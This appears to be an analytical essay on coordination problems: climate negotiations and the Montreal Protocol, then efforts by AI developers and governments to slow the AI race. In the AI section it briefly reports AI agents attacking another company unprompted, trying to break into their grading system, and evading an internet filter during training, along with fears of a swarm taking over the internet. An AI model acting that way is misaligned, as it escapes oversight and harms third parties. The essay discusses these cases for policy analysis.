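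In effect, the Paris Agreement let governments stop arguing about which principle of fairness to use. Under it, the two groups in the earlier example, whose offers fall 10 units short of the goal, would record their offers and leave the shortfall for later rounds.

Governments' climate pledges fall far short of the Paris Agreement's aim of keeping warming well below 2°C and preferably to 1.5°C. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that the world would warm by 2.3 to 2.5°C this century if governments met their pledges in full. On current policies the UN figure was 2.8°C, according to News' *US exit from Paris climate agreement takes effect* (2026), while the research group Climate Action Tracker put it at 2.6°C, according to The Brussels Times' *US leaves Paris climate agreement again, despite being world's 2nd largest emitter* (2026). On the UN's figures, full compliance would close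 only about a quarter to two-fifths of the gap between 2.8°C and 1.5°C, and the pledges are too weak to close the rest.

A UN report in October 2026 projected a hotter world than the previous year's report did, according to AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). KSL's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* gives the projected further warming this century as 2.2°F, or about 1.2°C.

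This doesn't prove that Kyoto's method would have worked better. Projected warming has fallen from the 3 to 3.5°C estimated around the time of the Paris summit. But solar power and batteries have also become much cheaper, so not all of the improvement is due to the agreement.

An agreement that is easy to join can also be easy to leave. The United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time on 27 January 2026, one year after giving notice. The UN expects the withdrawal to add about 0.1°C of warming. That month the Trump administration also announced that it would leave the UN climate convention. Outlook India's *Trump Withdraws US From More Than 60 Global Institutions* reported that it had already left, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) gives 2027 as the exit date.

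Nearly all the other members have stayed, including Argentina, whose president is close to Trump. If each country's membership had depended on confidence in the others, the second-largest emitter's departure might have led many more to leave. Perhaps it didn't because membership requires so little that governments can stay without relying on each other.

### Did the rule or the disagreement sink COP31?

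COP31 met in Antalya in November 2026. Türkiye and Australia had both wanted to host it, and they agreed that Türkiye would provide the venue and Australia would run the negotiations. *Kicking climate can down the road amid fears of another weak summit* (Dinakar, 2025) calls this arrangement unprecedented. The two countries jointly proposed the Antalya Pact, an overall political statement. Its last draft accepted that warming would pass 1.5°C but didn't mention fossil fuels.

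At COP31, the European Union, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the proposed text, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The conference ended two days late and, for the first time since Copenhagen, without an overarching agreement. This time, countries that wanted a stronger text used the veto. The EU refused to accept a weak result for the sake of consensus, according to Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal*.

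Vasilopoulos reports in *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* that Russia and 22 Arab countries led by Saudi Arabia were the main opponents of any explicit mention of phasing out fossil fuels. Under Chimutengwende's seven-eighths rule, those 23 countries could have blocked a stronger text if no more than 183 members voted. Under his three-quarters rule, they would have needed more than 20 allies to block it. A voting rule might therefore have produced a statement that named fossil fuels, but it wouldn't have made Saudi Arabia or Russia produce less oil.

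A country that depends on oil revenue may prefer no agreement to any agreement that would reduce its oil sales. If so, there is no deal that every member prefers, and the failure to agree isn't a meta-coordination problem. The oil exporters' long record supports this reading. In 1995 Kuwait wouldn't accept that existing commitments were inadequate. At COP31, Saudi Arabia and Russia also objected to a separate decision on cutting emissions, according to the Centre for Science and Environment, a Delhi research group quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026).

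The Turkish presidency's account suggests a bargaining failure instead. Presidency sources quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock* said that Saudi Arabia had accepted a reference to fossil fuels based on earlier decisions, and that the EU then objected to provisions on trade. The EU blamed the deadlock on the missing reference to fossil fuels. If the presidency is right, both sides could have accepted some statement on fossil fuels but failed to agree on the rest of the package. However, the sources had an obvious interest in blaming someone other than the chair.

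According to Vasilopoulos, the Saudi negotiator argued publicly that Arab nations had caused less than 2% of past emissions and that wealthy industrialised countries should bear the main responsibility. A government might say this because it wants better terms or because it wants no deal. Offering it money or more time would help to show which, since a government that wanted better terms should accept a large enough offer.

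According to Daily Sabah's *COP31 adopts 46 climate decisions as Türkiye secures $26B*, members of the conference still adopted 46 decisions by consensus, including one that settled a long dispute over how a climate adaptation fund is governed.

### What happened when governments could vote

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, prefers consensus but can vote. In April 2025 its environment committee approved the draft Net-Zero Framework with the support of 63 states. The framework would set a fuel standard that tightens over time and charge ships for emissions above their limit. It would cover ships over 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85% of shipping emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

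The committee still had to adopt the framework by a two-thirds majority. Before it met in October 2025, the United States threatened supporters with tariffs, port charges, sanctions and visa restrictions. Delegates then voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year. Head Topics' *IMO delays global shipping emissions fee decision until next year* (2026) attributes the motion to Saudi Arabia, while The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework* (2025) says the IMO's secretariat suggested it.

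An adjournment needs only a simple majority, so opponents could stop the framework with fewer votes than supporters needed to pass it. But the delay may also have prevented the framework's defeat. If only the 49 states that opposed the adjournment had backed adoption, they would have been 22 votes short of two-thirds of the 106 votes cast. Even if the framework had been adopted, states that together have more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned it by objecting in writing. Panama and Liberia, where a large share of the world's fleet is registered, were among the opponents in 2026, according to an observer quoted in cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026).

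Threats can work well against voters because a single vote is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose a small state values the framework at 20 but sees only a 1-in-50 chance that its vote will be decisive. The expected benefit of voting in favour is then 0.4, so a guaranteed penalty of 1 for doing so is enough to change its vote. If many states reason this way, the framework fails even though most of them want it.

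In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop its Net-Zero Framework. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers insisted that any framework rest on consensus, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The IMO's rules don't require consensus, so these states were also asking for a procedure that would give them a veto.

Support seems to have recovered somewhat by September. Observers thought that at least two-thirds of states favoured a central system for pricing emissions and collecting the money, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). Those states were not necessarily ready to vote for this text, however, and five more days of talks in November failed to resolve the differences. The committee had kept 4 December free to resume the adjourned session but extended its ordinary meeting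 over that day instead, so the rules cannot be adopted before 2027. They would take effect 16 months after adoption, in 2028 at the earliest.

### Going ahead without everyone

Ana Toni, chief executive of COP30, pointed out after COP31 in Antalya that governments had already agreed on much of what they must do, and that "implementing it does not require consensus". Some groups of countries have acted without it. At COP31 about 80 countries backed a Turkish initiative to raise electricity's share of world energy consumption to 35% by 2035, according to Centrum.cz's *Klimatická konference COP31 ztroskotala. Shodu ve třech oblastech ale přece jen přinesla*. (allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026) gives more than 90.) Another 24 countries supported a plan to make buildings more efficient.

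Countries that want to move away from fossil fuels held their own conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, in 2026. Such a meeting lets them work on plans without exporters present, but it can't bind the exporters. In Antalya, the EU cited the Santa Marta process as a sign of momentum, but the final draft still left out fossil fuels.

Carbon markets give members a more direct reason to coordinate. At COP30, Brazil, China, the EU and others launched a coalition to make their systems for pricing emissions more compatible. The EU also charges importers of goods such as steel and cement for the emissions from making them, and deducts any carbon price already paid abroad. A government that introduces its own carbon price can therefore keep revenue that would otherwise go to Europe. India calls the charge a trade barrier, so a measure that bypasses the consensus-based talks has created a new dispute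 within them.

Shipping shows how regional rules can win support for global ones. The EU and Britain already have rules similar to the Net-Zero Framework, and European shipowners face stricter requirements than their competitors. According to cash.ch, this is why the German shipowners' association wanted the IMO to adopt uniform rules. The same disadvantage could instead have led owners to lobby against the regional rules.

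Whether a coalition grows can depend on how large it is at the start. Suppose ten countries can each cut emissions at a cost of 10, and each cut is worth 2 to every country. A country that cuts loses 8 overall, so none does. Now suppose coalition members restrict trade with outsiders, and each member's restrictions cost each outsider 2. An outsider's trade losses then cancel its benefit from the members' cuts, so it gets 0. A country would rather stay out than join three others, because joining would give it 8 − 10 = −2, but it would rather join five others, because it would then get 12 − 10 = 2.

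A treaty can remove the risk of joining too early by taking effect only when six countries have ratified it. Ratifying then never leaves a country worse off, because with fewer than six members it costs nothing. (The example ignores what trade restrictions cost the members that impose them.)

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 used both devices. It controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. It could take effect only when at least 11 countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of these chemicals had ratified it, and it restricted trade in them with countries that stayed out. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and they have phased out about 99% of the controlled chemicals.

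The protocol also settled the kind of dispute that blocked Rule 42. Members first seek consensus on speeding up the cuts. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can make a decision that binds everyone. At first, that majority also had to represent half of the members' consumption of the chemicals. In 1990, members replaced this condition with separate majorities among developing countries and among other countries, much like the double majority that some climate negotiators proposed to Chimutengwende. In practice, members have decided by consensus, but an objector knows that the others could vote. Developing countries received ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that pays for their conversion to other chemicals.

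These rules dealt with an easier conflict of interests than the one over climate. A few companies made most CFCs, and the largest could expect to sell the substitutes. US government analysts estimated that the cuts would benefit Americans by far more than they cost, even if no other country acted. The United States therefore wanted the treaty and had little reason to free-ride. Oil exporters have no comparable substitute to sell, and fossil fuels matter far more to the world economy than CFCs did. The trade restrictions were also credible because members could easily stop trading CFCs with the few countries outside the treaty. The voting rule was therefore not the only reason the treaty worked, and adopting it in the climate convention would not necessarily produce the same result.

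### What carries over to AI

AI has far fewer essential participants than the climate convention, whose latest conference drew delegates from 196 countries. A handful of companies in the United States and China train the most capable models. As in the minimum-effort experiments, smaller numbers should make it easier for each participant to trust all the others, but they also make each one harder to do without. Eighty countries can reduce emissions even if the rest do nothing, but if none of them has a frontier developer, they can't slow a race between two countries that do. Outvoting the United States or China would achieve little unless the other countries could also penalize it.

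The ozone case is closer in this respect, because only a few producers mattered there too. Few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments could in principle deny chips to developers outside an agreement, as members of the Montreal Protocol denied trade to non-members. But nobody can offer AI companies a harmless substitute that would earn them as much, and the countries that control the chips would have to want the limit. A government with that much leverage can also use it to stop an agreement, as the United States showed at the IMO.

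act65 (2025), in *Why AGI is not like climate change*, argues that climate policy has three features that AGI lacks: the gains from defecting shrink as damage accumulates, governments face the same choice repeatedly, and everyone can see the damage. In this blogger's view, these features gradually turn climate policy from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, while AGI stays a prisoner's dilemma. The record gives the first half of this claim only weak support. After three decades of negotiations and growing damage, the United States is leaving the convention and oil exporters still resist naming fossil fuels. Damage needn't change the choice of a government that bears little of it.

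Climate negotiators, however, have been able to recover from failure because they meet repeatedly. They turned much of the Copenhagen accord into formal decisions a year later and reached the Paris Agreement five years after that. At COP32 in Addis Ababa in November 2027, they will continue working on the disputes left over from Antalya. AI negotiators can't count on another chance if one developer gains a lasting lead before they agree. act65 accepts that the race could become an assurance game if developers came to believe that racing would make them lose control of what they built. That change would have to come from evidence about AI, since waiting doesn't make winning the race less valuable.

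Conduct is also easier to monitor in climate policy than in AI, though less so than it was. In 2025 the US government withheld its emissions data from the UN for the first time, according to Newsmax's *US Formally Leaves Paris Climate Agreement* (2026). Others can still estimate most American emissions from fuel sales and satellite measurements. Large data centres are visible too, and inspectors could count the chips in them, but they could not tell from this what a company was training or how capable the result was. A limit on computing power would therefore be easier to verify than a limit on capabilities. The choice between the two also affects who gains from the agreement, so one side may reject the limit that is easier to verify.

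## What has happened as AI developers and governments tried to slow the race?

In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI developer to stop training its most powerful systems for six months, and no company did. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, attributes this to a lack of trust, since no company could be confident that the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to show researchers how later ones might go wrong. If other chief executives agreed with him, more trust wouldn't have produced a pause, because some companies wouldn't have wanted one.

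Governments then turned to voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies promised the White House to test models before release and to protect the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds set in advance. That amounted to a promise to pause, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the joint declaration.

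In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models' capabilities outran its safeguards. It removed this pledge in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The old pledge could have left Anthropic pacing while everyone else raced, an outcome worth 0 in the opening table. The new rule avoids that, but at most one developer can have a significant lead. If every developer adopted the rule and the race was close, none would pause.

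In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under the conditions Felstead quotes, several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged that someone would also need to specify what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who settles disputes. It left those questions open, so rivals had no definite terms to accept. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* calls the offer a pledge that "never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will always refuse. A sceptic quoted by Scientific American named Elon Musk as the most likely to refuse, saying he "would never slow down".

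### Three steps and an accord

By September, Amodei no longer presented a slowdown as an option for later. He gives two reasons in the first of his two essays on pacing. AI progress had sped up sharply since the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to break into the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

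He proposed three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives outside experts ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Democratic coordination: frontier developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
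- Global coordination: democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Amodei's precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Altman replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More*, and OpenAI made the same commitment on evaluators. Musk, who runs the developer xAI, also posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. OpenAI's commitment is the most informative of these replies because letting in outsiders is a burden that merely agreeing with a rival doesn't impose.

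Amodei expects competition to spread safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Once a few have done so, he writes, other companies take much more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying ahead also speeds up the field. This approach should work well for practices that are cheap and help with recruitment. But slowing down is expensive, and a rival that gains customers when another company slows down may not mind losing some recruits.

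Anthropic's evaluators come from METR, which reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A rival or a regulator could use that information. But thezvi argues that AI companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, since even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

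On 29 September, President Trump and the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Amodei sees it as support for steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The signatories accepted the same text at the same time, so each knows what the others have promised. But the promises concern oversight, and a company could keep all three while developing AI as fast as before.

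### What the companies held back on their own

In September OpenAI stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. The pause followed an incident in which an agent got around a filter on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI later said that the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). With these remarks, OpenAI came close to describing its own strategic uncertainty.

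Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, moving the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. It wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment, or how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. The Straits Times reports that it had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems, delayed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

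Anthropic also began experimenting with a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research meant to make later models more capable. Safety and security research may continue.

Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones (Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026)). Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival.

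The Tech Trenches blogger doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin, and the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic had also already told investors, in its IPO prospectus of 26 October, about a delay of "more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights. Meanwhile, it released two new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

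The blogger concedes that the prospectus also supports Anthropic's case, because a company that makes a false statement in one risks legal trouble. The delay is therefore probably real, but its motive is harder to judge. Stolen weights would hurt Anthropic commercially, so a developer that cared only about profit might also stop to secure them. OpenAI also had its own reasons to stop after its agents had attacked another company. The pauses show that both developers will give up some time even if their rivals don't, which we wouldn't expect if pacing alone were always as bad for a developer as it is in the opening table. But they don't show that either would accept a long delay while its rivals continued.

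Google did continue, releasing four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and it says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases do not by themselves show that Google exploited the others' restraint. A company usually trains a model some time before releasing it, so Google may have done most of this work before either pause. Anthropic also released models in November, during its own delay.

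### Two proposals on one day

Also on 30 November, both companies published proposals for the whole industry. Amodei asked for a law. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed common standards among developers.

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| **Who decides** | Congress writes the law; a qualified agency sets the thresholds | Developers agree on standards; society eventually decides how far AI may surpass people |
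| **What they would measure** | Capability, and whether safety has kept up | How well a model predicts text, alongside other tests; first of all, whether developers can monitor it |
| **What stops a developer** | Regulators can block training, internal use or release | A shared commitment not to cross a threshold without adequate safeguards |
| **Limit on self-improvement** | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model helps build its successors | Limits on superintelligence relative to people, which rise as safeguards improve |

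The law Amodei proposes would apply only to frontier companies. They would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power but does not say where to set them. Capability thresholds are harder for an agency to verify than caps on computing power.

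OpenAI offered a particular yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* pieces that actually came next, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives each correct piece of text a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives each 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation it has to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress on it, although the figures are commercially sensitive. Rivals get this information without having to agree to anything first.

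A limit based on perplexity would need many rules. Developers would have to use the same test text, keep it out of their training data and count the pieces in the same way, because models divide words differently. Later training by trial and error can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. And perplexity doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people, which is what OpenAI ultimately wants to limit. The proposal adds other evaluations to address some of these problems. It builds on an essay of 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who asked developers to agree on shared measures and on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

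The proposals differ less than rules X and Y in the earlier game, where backing different rules meant having no limit. Both make further progress depend on safety, a developer could follow both, and a government agency could use perplexity as one of its measures. The serious difference is over who makes the final decision when a developer thinks its model is safe and others don't. Diario TI reports Amodei's view that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that fails to comply could endanger the public, and that AI needs compulsory rules like those for aircraft and medicines. Altman called his own proposal "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot. OpenAI may come to favour government enforcement too, so it is too early to say that the companies have rejected each other's terms.

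The waiting period also may not slow AI enough. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In this model, a 14-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days and a 60-day wait delays it by 126. The effect is small because researchers keep using their current best model during the wait, and that model is only slightly worse than the new one.

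Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two". In these results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by about 2.1. Even if the ratio stayed at 2.1 for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. These figures come from one model, and Gould and Bostock tested only the wait. Capability thresholds might add a much longer delay. The wait would also give people two or three months to study each new AI model before it helped build another, which could be useful even if superintelligence arrived only slightly later.

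Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the shortest one Amodei wants for everyone. This makes sense if he thinks a longer wait is worthwhile only when rivals have to wait too. A critic could say that the company is asking others to wait longer than it will itself. Both descriptions fit, because a developer that fears being left behind will do less alone than under a common rule.

### Why competitors may not simply agree to slow down

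An agreement between the companies would be quicker than a law, but it might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. US courts usually judge such an agreement under the "rule of reason", which weighs its benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds "per se", without considering why the companies made them, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead argues that a coordinated pause could fall into this category, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell something.

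The risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which experts test frontier models for dangerous abilities. If a developer's model fails, it pauses work on that model and notifies the others, which pause work on similar models. They all resume once they can meet agreed safety standards. He considers several versions:

- If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk, because Section 1 requires an agreement.
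- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, and the auditor triggers the pauses, the scheme is easier to defend. But one company's failed test still makes its competitors produce less.
- If the companies sign a pausing agreement with each other, a court could condemn it per se.

The features that would make a pause trustworthy also make it legally risky. Developer A needs to know what developer B has promised, whether B is complying, and what will happen if it isn't. A prosecutor could use documents containing this information to prove that A and B had an agreement. The telephone call between company heads that Grace imagined could also become evidence.

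The companies couldn't be sure that a safety defence would succeed. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a professional association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because Congress had decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people who are not their customers. But a company would still risk years of litigation and triple damages. A friendly federal government couldn't remove that risk, because private parties and state attorneys general can bring their own cases.

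Officials have not settled whether antitrust law allows AI developers to agree on a pause. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which both enforce that law, opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Some respondents asked the agencies to protect cooperation on AI safety. Felstead wants the guidance to explain when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason, which would help without guaranteeing that any particular pause was legal. He doesn't want a general exemption because developers could use it to hide ordinary collusion.

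A law that required every developer to stop at a given threshold would mostly remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy. Each company would also need to trust one law instead of every rival, as in the earlier example with six developers. American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition, so the companies can ask for limits that they can't safely agree on in private. This may be part of why Anthropic and OpenAI have held so much of their discussion through public essays.

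Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for a company that does nothing, because it doesn't stop a developer from pausing alone, publishing its measurements or giving evaluators access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done some of this.

### The charge that safety is a pretext

A law can also be used to suppress competition. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, accuses Anthropic of this. According to OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, he says Anthropic's lobbyists want the law to cover any model that takes at least 10²⁵ calculations to train. Leading models take about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. A start-up that adapted a freely available model of the smaller size might then have to meet the same requirements as Anthropic.

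If Sacks has described the lobbying correctly, it is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the law should apply only to frontier companies. A threshold near 10²⁷ would cover the frontier developers and exempt most others. A company could have an honest reason to want a lower one, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. But it could also want a lower threshold to burden its smaller rivals, so its motive can't be inferred from the request. Anthropic could answer the charge by supporting a higher threshold that the agency could lower later.

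According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Others think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

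Congress may be readier to act in 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, discusses what this could mean for the proposals. President Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each house. Supporters also disagree about whether a federal law should stop the states from passing stricter ones. Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum in most areas and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even if they have obeyed the law. A developer that wanted one predictable set of rules might prefer the opposite on both points, so it could oppose a law like Amodei's while favouring regulation.

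### Washington and Beijing

Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). The same report described a new channel for the American and Chinese governments to discuss AI safety, which Amodei welcomed as a hotline for reporting incidents. The channel doesn't limit what either country builds, but it could prevent one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, and both would learn of some dangers at the same time.

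The two governments also agreed to hold further talks, with the next exchange due by November. The American side calls these the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese statement calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The Americans said both sides had accepted their term, while Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of it. The difference may only be one of style, but the governments could also find that they have not agreed on what to discuss. Talks about superintelligence would concern the few companies that might build it, whereas talks about AI could include trade in chips, military uses and access to the technology.

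Amodei's plan contains a bargaining problem. He wants Washington to seek safety agreements with Beijing while keeping its controls on exports of AI chips. He also wants limits on China's remote use of data centres, Diario TI reports. In his view, this would let American companies slow down without giving up the country's lead. To Beijing, it may look like the freeze in the earlier example, where the leader gets 4 and the follower gets 1. China would accept limits on its developers while the United States kept them short of chips. If China refused, that wouldn't prove it wants to race, because it might still accept a limit that let it catch up.

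The size of the American lead determines how much Washington can do without China. Taking Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months, a six-week delay uses up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead. If the United States alone adopted a 60-day wait and this cost its developers the 126 days that Gould and Bostock calculated, it would use up between a third and 70%. So Amodei can consistently claim that America has room to be careful, and Trump's worry about China can still apply to a delay of the length that Amodei hoped for. (The calculation assumes that Chinese developers don't slow down when American ones do. They might if they learn a good deal from American models.)

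The companies also disagree about China. Parekh notes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may download and modify. The White House accord is general enough that Nvidia signed it too, despite these disagreements.

### Waiting, haggling or unwilling?

Much of what Anthropic and OpenAI have done looks like waiting for others to act. Anthropic offered in June to slow down if its rivals did, and it now observes a shorter waiting period than the one it wants for all developers. A News reports that OpenAI wants common standards so that developers can be cautious without falling behind. These statements fit an assurance game, but a developer in a prisoner's dilemma would also want a rule that bound everyone. The statements are fairly good evidence that both companies would rather slow down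 together than race each other, but poor evidence of what either would do if it had a safe lead.

Disagreement over terms has mattered less so far. The two November proposals are compatible in most respects, and there has been little time to bargain over the differences. If a law became likely, disputes over thresholds, the powers of the states and who has to comply would probably become much sharper, and a company's view of the right threshold might change with its position in the race.

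Unwillingness explains more of what governments have done. Trump's objection could mean that he would accept limits if China did, or that he wants to win regardless of what China does. His remark about brakes is consistent with both, and so is his agreement to talk with Beijing, since he gives up little by discussing incidents. An American offer to limit development if China did the same would be much better evidence that he would accept mutual limits.

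Even Amodei doesn't want every form of restraint. In June his company expected to slow down or pause temporarily if its rivals verifiably did the same, but in November he called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might get there first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes developers can build it safely. Only the first reason depends on what others do. thezvi asks whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties, and presumes he wouldn't. If so, Amodei would reject an indefinite pause even if he trusted the other parties to comply, though such trust could still persuade him to slow down.

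The obstacles also reinforce each other. Antitrust law discourages the companies from making their own agreement, so they need the government, but the president doesn't want to slow down. His reason is China, whose government has little cause to accept limits designed to keep it behind. In January, Anthropic has to decide whether to begin its postponed training run. If it waits longer while Google and others go ahead, its restraint will put it at a disadvantage, which its six-week delay has not yet done.

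## Which rules for reaching agreement have been shown to help?

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they would do more if their rivals did too, but they have no procedure for turning these statements into an agreement. Economists have designed several such procedures and tested some on students. The experiments show fairly clearly that the rules of a negotiation affect its result. They provide less evidence on whether the parties would adopt a good rule if nobody imposed it on them.

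### One number for everyone

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed that governments negotiate a single global carbon price instead of a target for each country. Peter Cramton, David MacKay, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft summed up the idea as "I will if you will". A government that argues for a higher price knows the price will rise everywhere, so it can weigh its own costs against the benefit of everyone's cuts.

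Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation*, tested it in Munich with groups of four. Players could invest in a common project. Each unit invested paid 0.4 to player A, 0.4 to B, 0.8 to C and 0.6 to D, so anyone who invested alone lost money. Before investing, players chose whether to join a negotiation, exchanged proposals for three minutes and could then commit themselves. The experiment compared three kinds of commitment:

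- Separate: each participant commits only itself, as in the Paris Agreement.
- Tailored: participants must all agree on a list that sets an amount for each of them, as negotiators attempted before Kyoto.
- Uniform: each participant proposes a minimum for everyone taking part, and the lowest proposal binds them all.

Under the uniform rule, if all four take part and the minimum rises by one unit, A pays 1 and gets back 4 × 0.4 = 1.6. With three participants, A still gets back 1.2. If A's proposal isn't the lowest, it has no effect. A never has to invest more than it proposed, so it can safely propose the minimum it would most like everyone to accept. The best minimum for the group is 75 each.

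| Kind of commitment | Players who joined the negotiation | Investment with enforcement | Investment without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 83% | 45% | 34% |
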